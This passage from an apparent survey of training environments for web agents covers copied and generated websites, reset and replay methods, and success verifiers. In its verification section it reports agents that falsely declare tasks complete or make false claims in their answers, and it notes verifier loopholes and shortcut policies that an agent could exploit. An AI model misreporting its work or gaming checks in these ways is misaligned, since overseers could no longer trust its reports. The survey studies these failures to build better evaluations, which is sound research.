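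The refinement stage examines the code without displaying the pages, so it can miss a button that exists in the code but never appears on screen. A final agent therefore carries out the planned solution in a real browser, with a limit of 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74%) passed.

Weblica-Synth, the generated half of Kar and colleagues' collection, organises its small sites around skills for an agent to practise. AutoWebWorld, a 2026 project with 29 released sites, generates them from finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a complete list of the states a system can be in, together with the state that follows each permitted action:

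$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t)$$

For a very small shop, the states might be "basket empty", "lamp in basket" and "order placed". The function $\delta$ specifies that adding the lamp leads from the first state to the second, and that checking out leads from the second to the third. Because these rules exist before the pages do, a program can in principle search them for the shortest route to any state and check each of an agent's steps against them.

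Real websites have too many states to list individually. A page with 20 on/off filters has $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million, and the contents of the shopping basket add more states. A designer has to describe these states with general rules or leave most of them out. AutoWebWorld's sites are fairly compact, with about 22 pages each according to a count in *WebHarbor*.

### Copies of particular websites

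Generated sites give an agent plenty of practice, but no real company runs them. Other builders copy a particular website. REAL, a 2025 benchmark, consists of 11 hand-built replicas of real websites. An agent's changes persist during a task, but each session starts with the user already logged in.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduces VeriEnv, a system that uses a coding agent to copy websites. The agent, GPT-5.2, receives screenshots of a real website and writes the pages, the server code and a database of realistic content. It then opens the copy in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, and reports and repairs any faults. Building a site and generating its tasks takes an average of 83.5 minutes and costs an average of $3.60.

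The coding agent also writes a small library of Python functions that query the site's data. In one task on a copied apartment-listing site, a web agent has to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. A short program runs the same search through the library and builds the expected answer from the name and price it returns. This works like *WebFactory*'s task generation, except that the program gets the answer from the running site instead of a file. The answer will be wrong if the page and the library sort the listings differently, which can happen because a model wrote both.

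Chae and colleagues report a collection of 149 websites and 7,400 tasks. Their analysis of failures covers 136 candidate sites, of which 97 passed the filters. They trained their general-purpose agents on 97 sites. Most of the rejected sites lacked a working start-up script or failed during task generation. Sites built around documents or video, such as arXiv and YouTube, were harder to copy, though a dummy PDF or sample video can stand in for the real files.

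Human reviewers play a much larger part in *WebHarbor*. The project starts from a list of tasks that specify the pages, data and actions the copy of the website must support. A coding agent explores the real website in a browser and builds a version with its own database and images. Some of the images come from the original, and others are similar ones from public sources. The agent then attempts each task on the copy. When it reaches a missing page or a form that doesn't save anything, it adds the missing part and restarts the task from a clean copy of the data.

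A separate stage makes the tasks harder to complete by accident. If a search for a hotel with a pool returns only one hotel, an agent can click on it without reading anything. The instructions for this stage therefore require at least six results for each natural search and at least five near misses, items that fail exactly one condition. Alfama and Chiado are near misses in the example above. The coding agent also removes shortcuts, such as an answer in a product's title or a sort order that always puts the correct item first.

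Human reviewers then compare each copy with the real website and carry out every task themselves. Each site goes through two or three rounds of review, which last one to two hours each. Reviewing all 153 sites therefore takes about 300 to 900 hours, in addition to the time contributors spend directing the coding agents.

The agent also has to log in to a test account for 1,117 of the 3,518 tasks on these sites. Each copy's test accounts have saved items, past orders and other history. In one task on the copy of Thumbtack, a site for hiring local tradespeople, the user has ants in the kitchen. The agent must log in, look up typical prices, request quotes from highly rated exterminators, hire the one with the most reviews, mark the job as complete and leave a five-star review. By comparison, *WebHarbor* found explicit login instructions in only two of AutoWebWorld's 4,322 tasks.

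Xie and colleagues tried to remove the manual work on each site. Their system, WebAnything, takes a website's address and has an agent explore the site. The agent records the page structure, fonts and images, along with what the screen shows before and after each action. These pairs help because a screenshot of a closed menu doesn't show what the menu contains. The agent then builds a local version of the site with its own data.

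A second agent, which can't edit the code, tests a frozen copy against the recorded evidence. If the evidence shows that the copy is wrong, the builder repairs it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system checks the real website again. In the copy of Figma, a design tool, the comment box appeared in the wrong place. The builder already had a record of where it belonged, so it corrected the position without another visit.

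Having a separate tester seems worthwhile. In 219 pairs of reports where the builder's own checks had passed, the independent tester passed 56, failed 139 and couldn't reach the source website for the other 24. Not every failure was a real fault, because the two checks often covered different things or different versions of the site, but Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in 39 cases. In one, the builder had reported no broken images across 25 pages of a copied site, but the tester found broken images in the same version.

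The collection contains 244 sites. To be counted, a site only has to start and show a home page, and the home pages for Cohere and United Airlines were blank. The recorded model cost for 84 of the sites averages $2.63 per site, with a median of $1.60. These figures are lower bounds because they exclude the cost of running the browsers and some model calls that had no recorded price. In a subset of 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed the system's checks, 15 ran into blocks on the real website, 6 failed, and 5 had no report.

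The main practical differences between these collections are as follows:

| Collection | Sites | Starting point | Where the site keeps its state | Human work on each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebFactory* | 10 | A recipe for each type of site | Versioned data files | None in the standard process |
| Zhang and colleagues (InfiniteWeb) | At least 200 | A short description and a design image | Browser storage | None in the standard process |
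| Yuan and colleagues (WebForge) | 934, one per task | A task plan | Browser storage | None in the standard process |
| Chae and colleagues (VeriEnv) | 149 reported, 97 used in the main training | Screenshots of a real website | Database | None in the standard process |
| *WebHarbor* | 153 | A real website and a list of tasks | Database | Direction of the coding agent and 2–3 reviews of 1–2 hours |
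| Xie and colleagues (WebAnything) | 244 | The address of a real website | Database | None recorded after set-up, for the 85 sites with records |

How a site stores data affects what it can do. Browser storage needs little setup and is easy to clear, and it is enough for a basket or a list of favourites. A database suits sites with several accounts, where one user's message should appear in another's inbox.

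### Testing looks and function separately

A copied website can look right and still not work. In *WebHarbor*'s pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. At least one site had both kinds of fault, but many may have had only one. Coding agents often overlooked these problems even when they could complete the intended tasks.

Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students to rate function and appearance separately for a sample of their sites. Navigation and forms worked in every case, login in 95%, filters in 88% and search in 81%. The average across all functions was 90%. The students rated the sites' appearance at 4.7 out of 5, where a 5 allows at most two very minor visual faults. The scale measures whether a site looks professional and finished. It doesn't require a close match with the original, so a site could score highly even if the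 real company's customers wouldn't recognise it.

Xie and colleagues measured the match directly. They compared pages from WebAnything and *WebHarbor* with saved versions of the real pages, using five websites that both projects had copied and 14 page states. One of their measures compares the colours of corresponding pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255:

$$\text{Pixel Similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute difference}}{255}$$

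This measure overstates the similarity of pages with a lot of empty space. An all-white page and a page that is white except for a black tenth still score 0.9. A second measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small patches, so it is more sensitive to a misplaced column or heading.

The third measure, Text F1, ignores appearance and compares words. Precision $P$ is the share of the copy's words that also occur in the original, and recall $R$ is the share of the original's words that occur in the copy:

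$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If both pages have 100 words and 26 of them match, the score is 0.26, which is about what *WebHarbor* achieved. WebAnything did better on all three measures:

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Similarity | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| SSIM | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Text F1 | 0.854 | 0.262 |

Three annotators who compared the copies without knowing which system had made them agreed with the overall result. They preferred WebAnything's version in 12 of the 14 states, with two ties. They found severe differences from the original in six of *WebHarbor*'s pages and in none of WebAnything's.

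This comparison has some problems. The saved originals of the Apple and ESPN pages had rendering faults, and leaving out those two websites narrows the gap in SSIM to 0.805 against 0.689. For Text F1, the researchers extracted the original text with JavaScript switched off and the copies' text with it switched on, which could make matching pages look different. I also expect *WebHarbor* to lose points for its near misses.

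*WebHarbor* deliberately adds products that the real page doesn't have and moves answers out of titles. Both changes improve the tasks but make the text less like the original.

The ranking reversed when Xie and colleagues cut off the network and tested searches, forms, navigation and changes to saved data on the copies of the same five websites. WebAnything supported 15 of the 20 planned capabilities and passed 19 of 30 individual tests, while *WebHarbor* supported 16 and passed 23. WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary, for example, gave no message when someone looked up a word that doesn't exist. *WebHarbor*'s copy of Apple's shop kept the shopping bag after a restart but lost the login session.

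A difference of one capability, or even four tests, is too small to show that *WebHarbor*'s sites work better in general, but it does show that the large visual advantage didn't bring a functional one. An agent that works from screenshots needs sites that both look and work like real ones. If the layout is wrong, it may learn to look for buttons where real websites don't have them, and if the buttons do nothing, it can't learn what happens after a click.

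Cutting off the network matters for these tests, as it does for recordings. VeriEnv's copy of a weather site returned a server error on its New York page when offline, because the page depended on an outside service. In a separate comparison on five websites, VeriEnv's copies passed 21 of 33 tests and those from WebAnything's collection passed 29. However, four of the five WebAnything copies included material imported from existing directories, so the result is better evidence about those five sites than about the automatic process that built the rest of the collection.

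Some parts of a website are hard to copy by any of these methods. *WebHarbor* replaces interactive maps and live price tickers with approximations or static images. The builders see only what the browser receives, so they also have to guess the rules that run on the company's servers, such as how a shop ranks search results or when it rejects a discount code.

### Rights in the copied designs

Closer copies of real sites raise a legal question that generated sites mostly avoid. A company may hold rights in its page designs, logos, photographs and text, and its terms of service may forbid copying. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that third parties may have rights in the material it uses. It says its sites are intended for research, not commercial imitation, and that anyone who reuses or redistributes them is responsible for respecting the relevant licences.

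Chae and colleagues recommend copying only websites whose owners have given permission, or using templates made for the purpose. They also suggest making copies of sensitive processes less faithful, because a realistic practice site could help someone train an agent for large-scale scraping or account abuse. Xie and colleagues point out that public access to a page doesn't necessarily give anyone permission to reproduce, change or redistribute it.

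Sites with invented brands carry less of this risk, but still some. InfiniteWeb, for example, takes its colours, fonts and layouts from screenshots of real pages, after excluding pages whose robots.txt files (instructions to automated visitors) disallow such use.

Permission also affects whether other researchers can repeat an experiment. Xie and colleagues suggest that future releases could focus on the construction software and evaluation methods, and include the copied sites only where licences allow. Without the copies, another group could run the same software on the same addresses, but the websites would have changed by then, so the resulting training sites would be different.

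## Resetting a site and repeating a run exactly

An agent can take the same actions twice on the same controllable site and reach different states. For example, the basket may still contain an item from the previous attempt, or the calendar may open on a different month. A site is deterministic if the same starting state and the same actions always produce the same states. In the notation used earlier, the transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ then assigns probability 1 to one next state and 0 to all others.

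### What has to stay the same

The site's data is only one of the things that researchers have to hold fixed:

| What can vary | How the same actions can go wrong | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Site data | A product has sold out or moved down the list | Restore the same data before each attempt |
| Clock | A calendar opens on another month | Start the server and browser at a stored time |
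| Random numbers | A shop shuffles its recommendations | Store the random seed and use it again |
| Session identity | The page shows another user's basket or recently viewed items | Use the same test account and clear old cookies |
| Order of network responses | The screenshot shows a list before its results arrive | Wait for the page to settle |
| Animations | A click lands on a menu that is still sliding open | Skip the animations |
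| Viewport (the visible area of the page) | A narrower window moves the button | Use the same width, height and scaling |
| Browser version | Fonts and form controls take up different amounts of space | Keep one version, with its fonts |

Viewports differ between projects. Kar and colleagues use 1280 × 720 pixels and *WebHarbor*'s experiments use 1280 × 1000, so a click stored as a pixel position in one set-up could miss its target in the other.

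Some of these causes interact. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not which script uses each number. Suppose one script on a shop's page chooses a banner and another shuffles the recommendations, and each takes a random number when its data arrives. If the data arrives in the opposite order on the next run, the scripts swap numbers and the page looks different despite the same seed.

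### A date picker with the wrong clock

Suppose that on 12 May 2026 someone records a trajectory in which an agent books a hotel room for 20 May. The date picker opens on the current month, with weeks starting on Monday, and 20 May is the Wednesday in the fourth row. The trajectory stores the click as a pixel position.

A researcher repeats the same actions on 3 June without setting the clock. The picker now opens on June, where the Wednesday in the fourth row is the 24th. The site accepts the booking and shows a normal confirmation page, so the mistake is easy to miss. On 28 May, the same click would have failed differently, because the picker would have greyed out 20 May as a past date.

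The server and browser clocks need to show the same time. If the browser's clock reads 12 May but the server's reads 3 June, the agent can select 20 May and the server will reject it as a past date. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a project that turns interactive web apps into programming tasks, therefore shifts the clocks of the application server, database and browser by the same amount. Each replay starts at the time stored with the original run.

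Time then passes at its normal speed, so timeouts still work. A frozen clock would be simpler, but a ten-minute login session would never expire. With a running clock, however, a slower replay reaches each step at a later time. If the original run started at 23:58, the date could change at a different step in the replay, so starting at midday is safer.

### Waiting until the page is ready

What an agent sees also depends on when the browser takes the screenshot. If the browser always waits one second after a click on "search", the screenshot shows the results when the server takes 0.9 seconds but not when it takes 1.1. The site reaches the same state either way, but the agent may act differently because it saw a different screenshot.

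*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed wait with a count of unfinished requests. The system hooks into the two browser functions that scripts normally use to fetch data and updates a counter whenever a request starts or finishes. The agent receives its next observation only after a quiet period, for example 500 milliseconds with no unfinished requests. If the page doesn't become quiet within a time limit, the system returns an explicit error, so the training code can treat the attempt as a technical failure.

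The count can still be misleading. A page that checks for new prices every 300 milliseconds never goes half a second without a request, and a script that pauses for a second between two requests looks finished during the pause. Waiting half a second after each action also adds at least 15 seconds over 30 actions. The sites that Kar and colleagues generated run locally without a server, so their system can skip this wait.

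It is hard to tell how much the better timing helps agents. With WebServ, the language model GPT-4o completed 43.3% of WebArena's tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, compared with 10.0% in another group's test without it. But WebServ also changes how the agent sees a page, for example by marking elements that a person could tell were clickable from the cursor. When Lu and colleagues removed only those visual cues, the score fell to 23.3%.

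Even a page with no network traffic can behave differently from one run to the next. *RepliCore* (2026), a paper on repeatable simulations in browsers, describes how a browser takes events from several queues, redraws the page on its own schedule and exchanges messages with background scripts. The order of these events can differ slightly between runs. An earlier system, Mugshot, could record and replay the execution of JavaScript programs. This helps reproduce a past run, but an agent in training takes new actions that aren't in any recording.

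### Ways to reset a site

Before each attempt, the system has to undo everything the previous agent changed. For sites without a server, such as those in Weblica-Synth, a fresh browser session is enough.

*WebHarbor* also has to restore each site's database. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting database and creates a new working database from it when an attempt begins. It tests restarting and resetting separately, because an order should survive a restart but disappear after a reset.

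A database copy doesn't always capture all of a site's state. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUA-Sandbox* that a site also has state derived from its main data, such as caches and search indexes. If an agent posts a review and the system then restores only the database, the review disappears from the product page but may still turn up in a search.

Late requests are harder to notice. If the agent's last click started a slow purchase, the server might write the order into the database just after the reset, which would put it in the next attempt's starting state. CUA-Sandbox first pauses new actions and lets unfinished ones complete. It prepares the whole clean state, then switches to it. It also gives each state a version number and rejects any request that belongs to an old version.

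Connected sites have to be reset together. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* describes a simulated web in which shops, email and identity services share a network. Researchers can return this whole web to a fixed starting state. If they reset only the shop, the inbox would still contain a confirmation for an order that the shop had no record of.

Some experiments also need to return to the middle of an attempt, for example to try several actions from the same half-completed form. The form's contents may exist only in the browser's memory, so copying the database won't preserve them. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses CRIU, a tool that saves running programs, to store the browser's memory along with the files in its container. Several separate branches can then start from one saved state. The system compares screenshots and task results before and after restoration, but according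 to the paper, a match doesn't prove that the complete state is the same or that future runs will be identical.

Without such a snapshot, the system must start again and repeat every action up to that point. *DeltaBox* (2026), a study of sandboxes for AI agents, measured both approaches. Copying the files and repeating the actions took 14.2 seconds. Repeating the actions accounted for 51% of that time, copying for 4%, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes for most of the rest. Two systems that saved a snapshot of a whole virtual machine restored it in well under a second, although each took about another second to save it.

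The published times cover different amounts of work:

| Method | What it restores | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh browser storage (Kar and colleagues) | Baskets and other values on a site with no server | 0.05–0.15 s | Set-up or reset on a local machine |
| Database copy (*WebHarbor*) | Accounts, orders and other records | 6.68 s on average | Reset, data transfer and management of the sandbox |
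| New container from a shared disk image (Lu and colleagues) | The server's files, including its database | 1.78 s on average | Launch of the container |
| Virtual machine snapshot (*DeltaBox*) | Files and running programs | 0.42–0.64 s | Restoration until the agent can respond |
| File copy and repeated actions (*DeltaBox*) | Files and the effects of earlier actions | 14.2 s | Copying, restarting and repeating |

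*WebHarbor*'s mean reset time is roughly 45 to 130 times the figure from Kar and colleagues, but it includes moving data and the work of Orchard, the software that manages its sandboxes. Copying the database may be a small part of that time, so the gap doesn't show that copying a database is that much slower than clearing browser storage. *WebHarbor*'s median reset took 6 seconds, and the slowest tenth took 9 seconds or more.

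Even resets this slow are practical in training. At 6.68 seconds each, the resets for OpenWebRL's roughly 54,000 trajectories would take about 100 hours in sequence, or about an hour if 100 browsers ran in parallel.

### Separate copies for parallel attempts

Resetting a site between attempts doesn't help if two agents use the same copy at once. If one agent cancels an order while another is reading the order list, the list changes for no reason the second agent can see. Lu and colleagues say that WebAgent-R1, an earlier reinforcement learning project, allowed this sharing. WebServ gives each agent its own container.

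The main obstacle is disk space. In ordinary Docker containers, changing a small part of a file creates a new copy of the whole file, and a shop's database may be several gigabytes. WebServ's containers share one original disk image, and each stores only the small blocks it changes. For WebArena's shop, this reduced the disk space for each copy from 6.78 GiB to 28 MiB. Two hundred copies would need about 5.5 GiB of disk, compared with more than 1,300 GiB in Docker. They would still need about 350 GiB of memory, because memory use per copy was slightly higher than with Docker.

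Launch time fell from 8.96 seconds to 1.78. Lu and colleagues launched ten containers in a row and timed the last eight, so the computer already had much of the data in memory. They also report that a shop in Docker takes about a minute to start, which suggests that the 8.96 seconds leaves out part of the wait in ordinary use.

CUA-Sandbox also lets many attempts share the running server software, while each keeps its own data. In tests with eight environments at once, it completed attempts up to 6.2 times as fast as Docker and used as little as a ninth of the memory per environment.

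Yan and colleagues tested whether the sharing affected results by running four models on three benchmarks in both CUA-Sandbox and Docker. CUA-Sandbox had the higher success rate in all 12 comparisons, though they describe its rates as comparable or improved. The difference was 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points in 11 comparisons and 10 points in the other, which used desktop tasks. If the two systems behaved identically, Docker should have had the higher rate at least a few times by chance. Slow responses in Docker may have caused more failures. Whatever the reason, researchers shouldn't compare scores from the two systems directly.

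### Checking a run by replaying its actions

An agent can act differently from run to run even on a deterministic site, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested six agents on WebStep, a benchmark with 1,800 tasks on ten deterministic sites. They set the temperature to 0 for three agents, which should make each give the same output for the same input. A fourth ran at 0.7, following its developers' settings. The other two ran on the servers of OpenAI and Anthropic, where outside researchers can't rule out random variation or changes to the service. Chung and colleagues saw little variation across repeated runs but could not guarantee exact repetition.

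Reinforcement learning needs this variety among attempts, but to test the site on its own, researchers have to stop the model from making new choices. Trajectory replay runs a stored sequence of actions again from the same starting state and checks whether the same states result. *WebFactory* uses this to filter trajectories before training:

1. A strong agent attempts the task, and the system stores the random seed and the version of the site.
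2. At each step, the system logs the page's identity, a hash of the viewport, the set of key nodes on the page and the agent's action. It also logs changes to the basket, form values and page elements.
3. The system runs the trajectory again with the same seed.
4. It compares the hashes of the viewport, key-node set and basket, and rejects the trajectory if any of them differ.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a larger piece of data. Different data almost always gives a different code, so the system can compare two codes instead of two full screenshots. In the hotel example, the viewport hash would differ as soon as the picker opened on June. Comparing the baskets can reveal a difference that isn't on screen, such as two lamps where the first run had one.

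Small faults add up over a long run. If each step reproduces 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 steps of a run reproduce is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

For 95% of such runs to reproduce, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable. A single replay is also a weak test, because a trajectory with this fault would pass it 74% of the time. It would pass ten replays in a row only about 5% of the time.

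Real faults are unlikely to be independent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 111 trajectories of coding agents fixing software problems, and 80 of them (72%) reproduced exactly. The others contained commands whose output can change from run to run, such as those that print random tokens. Runs that stopped early tended to replay better, probably because they rarely reached such commands.

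These were coding tasks, but faults on websites probably cluster in a similar way. A confirmation page with a random order number will differ on every replay, while a page of fixed text may never differ. Finding the first step that differs is therefore more useful than knowing how reliable steps are on average.

### The cost of exact repetition

A hash changes even when the difference in the data doesn't matter. A blinking text cursor, visible in one screenshot and hidden in the next, could cause a correct trajectory to be rejected. *WebHarbor* has to guard against a similar problem because it requires a reset database to match the original byte for byte. SQLite, the database software, may update its internal records when a program saves a transaction that changes nothing. The check would then fail even though every account and order was the same. *WebHarbor*'s instructions therefore require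 the start-up code to stop before saving anything if the data is already there.

Researchers can also leave changeable parts out of the comparison, but this carries the same risk as ignoring too many parameters in traffic replay. For example, leaving out the prices on a page would make its hash more stable but would hide a wrong price. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* sets rules in advance for which differences to ignore, and drops trajectories that still don't match, because continuing from an altered state would mean studying a different run.

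However, dropping trajectories that fail to replay changes the mix of training data. If each step replays correctly 99% of the time, a 5-step trajectory passes about 95% of the time and a 30-step one about 74%. The filter removes a larger share of long tasks, and of tasks on pages with changing content, which agents will often encounter on live websites.

An agent may also memorise a state that never changes. If every attempt at the earlier Lisbon hotel task starts from the same list, with Baixa second, an agent that learns to click the second result will earn the same reward as one that compares the prices, ratings and pools.

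A site can be repeatable without always showing the same content. Each WebStep task has its own seed, which determines the products, messages and user profiles on the site. In training, a group of attempts at the same task could share one seed, so that they can be compared fairly. The next group could use a different seed, which would change details such as the position of the correct hotel.

Deterministic sites leave out some features that changing the seed doesn't restore. Chung and colleagues say that their sites lack content that updates during a visit, page elements that load late and personalised recommendations. An agent that always receives a fully loaded page has little reason to learn when to wait, but waiting made up 24.1% of the actions in *WebFactory*'s trajectories.

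## Checking whether the agent succeeded: key nodes, final states and judges

An agent may declare a task finished when it isn't. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) describes an agent that had to track a customer's rebate on the website of Menards, a US home-improvement chain. The agent opened the tracking form, left it blank and stopped, reasoning that it had guided the user to the right place.

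Researchers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment. They can check whether the agent completed particular steps, inspect what it changed on the site, or use another model to judge the attempt. These methods can give different results for the same attempt, so an agent's score depends partly on which one the researchers use.

### Key nodes on live websites

Mind2Web's original test fails an agent for leaving the recorded path. To avoid this in their test for live websites, Pan and colleagues introduced key nodes, which are pages, elements or values that every successful attempt has to reach.

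In one example, the agent has to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. It can start from the home page or a search engine, and it can choose the genre before or after sorting by popularity. But it must open the page of upcoming films, select the adventure genre and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes.

To find the key nodes, an annotator goes through the clicks and entries in a demonstration and decides which ones the task requires. If the effect of a required step shows in the page's address, the new address is the key node. Otherwise, the key node is the element the person clicked or the value they entered. Annotators check the address first because addresses tend to survive a redesign better than an element's position in the page's code.

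A program then compares the agent's run with each key node:

| What the program compares | How strictly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | Exact match, inclusion of a given text, or a language model's reading of the meaning | After a search on Yelp for parking with free wi-fi, the address must include `WiFi.free` |
| Element's position in the page's code | Exact match only | On the games shop Steam, the agent must click the button that adds all of a game's extra content to the basket |
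| Value in an element | Exact match, inclusion or meaning | On the clothing site Uniqlo, a language model decides whether the agent searched for Washington, D.C. |

If an agent reaches $k$ of a task's $n$ key nodes, its completion rate for the task is $k/n$, but the task counts as a success only if $k = n$. The best agent in the main experiment, based on GPT-4, had a completion rate of 48.8% and a success rate of 23.1%.

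The agent must have done well on some tasks and badly on others to reach a completion rate of 48.8%, rather than typically getting halfway. The tasks have 4.5 key nodes on average, so an agent with an independent 48.8% chance at each node would finish only about 4% of the tasks ($0.488^{4.5}$).

Scoring by key nodes can also change which agent looks best. On a sample of 40 tasks, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, matched 44.3% of the recorded actions, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live websites, GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the key nodes and MindAct 25.5%. But the sites had changed in the year since MindAct was trained, so the different scoring explains only part of the reversal.

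The method takes a lot of human work. One person annotated each task and two others reviewed it. The group started with 780 tasks from Mind2Web and dropped 96 that no longer worked and 142 that were ambiguous or had no clear key nodes. Within three months, 7 of the remaining 542 tasks had expired and 11 needed new annotations. A program that regularly replays the stored steps helps find these cases.

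Pan and colleagues found that checking only the last key node was enough to establish success in just 46 of the 104 test tasks. In the other 58, an agent could reach that node without having met all the requirements. They conclude that checking only the outcome is inadequate on websites that researchers can't fully reproduce. This conclusion applies less to a controllable site, where a program can inspect much more than the last page.

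Pan and colleagues also used key nodes to guide agents during a task. After each action, a model assessed the agent's progress and decided whether the task was complete. When GPT-4 assessed a GPT-4-based agent without key nodes, the completion rate on 130 tasks fell from 46.9% to 42.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to overconfident verdicts and poor feedback accumulating in the agent's memory. When GPT-4 had guidance based on the human-labelled key nodes, the rate rose to 52.3%.

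They conclude that human-labelled progress signals help, but the share of tasks the agent fully completed fell from 16.9% to 13.8% without the labels and to 12.3% with them. With the labels, the agent got further on average but finished about six fewer tasks. The assessing model also decided when to stop, so it may have ended some attempts just before the last step.

### Ordered key nodes and a hotel booking

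*WebFactory* uses key nodes offline, taking them from the gold path stored with each task. After an agent produces a trajectory, a filter checks that it visited the required nodes in the right order. This check is separate from the replay test in the previous section because a run can repeat perfectly and still be wrong.

Suppose that an agent has to book the cheapest hotel in Lisbon with a pool and a rating of at least 4, for two nights from 20 May. In the earlier list of four hotels, the right choice is Baixa. An annotator might choose these key nodes:

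1. The address of the results page includes `city=lisbon`.
2. The address includes `pool=yes`.
3. The agent opens Baixa's page.
4. The check-in field contains 20 May.
5. The agent reaches the confirmation page.

One agent completes the first four steps but never presses "confirm", so it scores 4 out of 5 without booking a room. A second agent enters the dates on the home page together with the city. It therefore reaches node 4 before nodes 2 and 3, and a check that requires the nodes in order fails it even though it books the right room.

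A third agent selects 20 May, reopens the date picker to check the price, accidentally clicks 21 May and confirms. It has reached all five nodes in order but booked the wrong dates. A fourth agent reads the descriptions of all four hotels instead of using the pool filter, and books Baixa correctly.

| Run | Key nodes | All nodes in any order | All nodes in order | Correct reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
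| Stops before confirming | 4 of 5 | Fail | Fail | No |
| Enters the dates first | 5 of 5 | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Changes the date by mistake | 5 of 5 | Pass | Pass | No |
| Reads the list without filtering | 4 of 5 | Fail | Fail | Yes |

The first and last runs have the same score, but only the last did what the user asked. The annotator wrongly treated the pool filter as indispensable. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not foresee every route, which can penalise correct attempts. A better fifth node would require the confirmation page to show Baixa and the correct dates. That node alone would catch the third agent's error.

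The ordered check does less harm in *WebFactory* than it would in a public benchmark, because it selects training data. If it wrongly rejects a run, the project loses one trajectory. But if it keeps rejecting unusual routes, an agent trained on the remaining data will learn only one way to book a hotel.

### Inspecting the final state

A verifier is a program that decides whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the site's state or the agent's answer. On a controllable site, it can check directly for the intended result, such as a reservation, regardless of the steps the agent took.

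*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) checks the final state of its 11 replicas of real websites. The sites keep bookings, messages and other changes in the browser's local storage. When the agent finishes, a program finds what has changed from the initial contents and compares those changes with a list of expected values. The agent earns 1 if every value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. Exact matching is practical because the sites' data and dates are fixed.

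In the hotel task, the expected difference would be one new reservation at Baixa from 20 to 22 May. The second and fourth agents would pass, and the other two would fail. The list must also rule out unwanted changes, because if the program checked only that the right reservation exists, an agent that also booked Alfama by mistake would pass.

Some results don't have a single correct value. In one *REAL* task, the agent has to rebook the user's last highly rated place in London and send the landlord a message that mentions the previous stay. There are many good ways to write the message, unlike the dates, which are either right or wrong. For tasks that ask for information, Garg and colleagues use an LLM judge with written criteria for each task. If a task requires both an action and an answer, the agent has to pass both checks.

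*REAL* also contains deliberately impossible tasks, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist. The correct final state for such a task is usually the initial state, so an agent that did nothing would pass if the verifier checked only the state. The verifier also needs evidence that the agent recognised and reported the problem.

In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues use a program to check the agent's answer against the copied site's database. In the apartment-listing task described earlier, the answer must include the name of the cheapest listing, Reed-Hill Apartments. This "include" rule tolerates differences in wording, but an agent could presumably satisfy it by listing every apartment in the city.

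A recorded site has no working database, so the verifiers in WARC-Bench inspect the page or the agent's answer instead. Srivastava and colleagues use four types:

- A JavaScript function reads the state of the page. For example, `document.querySelector('#riskslider').value=='4'` checks that a slider is at 4.
- An address matcher checks which page the agent has reached.
- A text matcher compares the agent's answer with a stored one.
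- A JSON matcher compares named values, such as a total towing fee of 657.

These verifiers suit short tasks with only one possible end state.

### Errors in the verifiers

A deterministic verifier can still be wrong. In a small sample of VeriEnv's tasks, with 30 cases and two human raters for each, the verifier was right only 76% of the time. Most errors arose because a database reset hadn't preserved the random seeds, so the site contained different data from when the verifier was written. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the validation programs reliably finds and fixes this fault.

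Answer formats cause other errors. Srivastava and colleagues' human testers sometimes failed because they wrote the answer in slightly the wrong format. A more tolerant comparison can accept wrong answers. During training, *WebFactory* accepts an answer if its Text F1 score, which measures shared words, is at least 0.5. If the stored answer is "140 dollars per night" and the agent replies "165 dollars per night", three of the four words match, so the score is 0.75 and the wrong price passes. Storing only the number would avoid this.

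Verifiers can also reject valid solutions that their designers didn't foresee. Xue and colleagues report results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 human-judged trajectories. On its WebArena tasks, human reviewers passed 55.1% of attempts by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the official rules passed only 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. The reviewers may have missed some errors that weren't visible on screen, but the gaps are large enough to suggest the rules were too strict.

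The rules were sometimes too lenient as well as too strict. Across the whole collection, people agreed with 83.8% of the passes the rules awarded, so about one pass in six was wrong.

### How LLM judges work and how often they are right

An LLM judge can accept a route or wording that nobody anticipated, and it works on live websites. Its accuracy depends heavily on its input. The last screenshot alone doesn't show whether the agent set a filter three pages earlier, but the full set of screenshots may be too much to process, because some agents take more than 100 steps.

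Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which works in three stages. A model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the screenshots that score above a threshold. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

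WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer because agents often make false claims there. Xue and colleagues found that such claims frequently caused WebVoyager's judge to pass failed attempts, and they suggest this may have inflated earlier scores. However, a judge that ignores the answer could pass an agent that found the right page but reported the wrong price.

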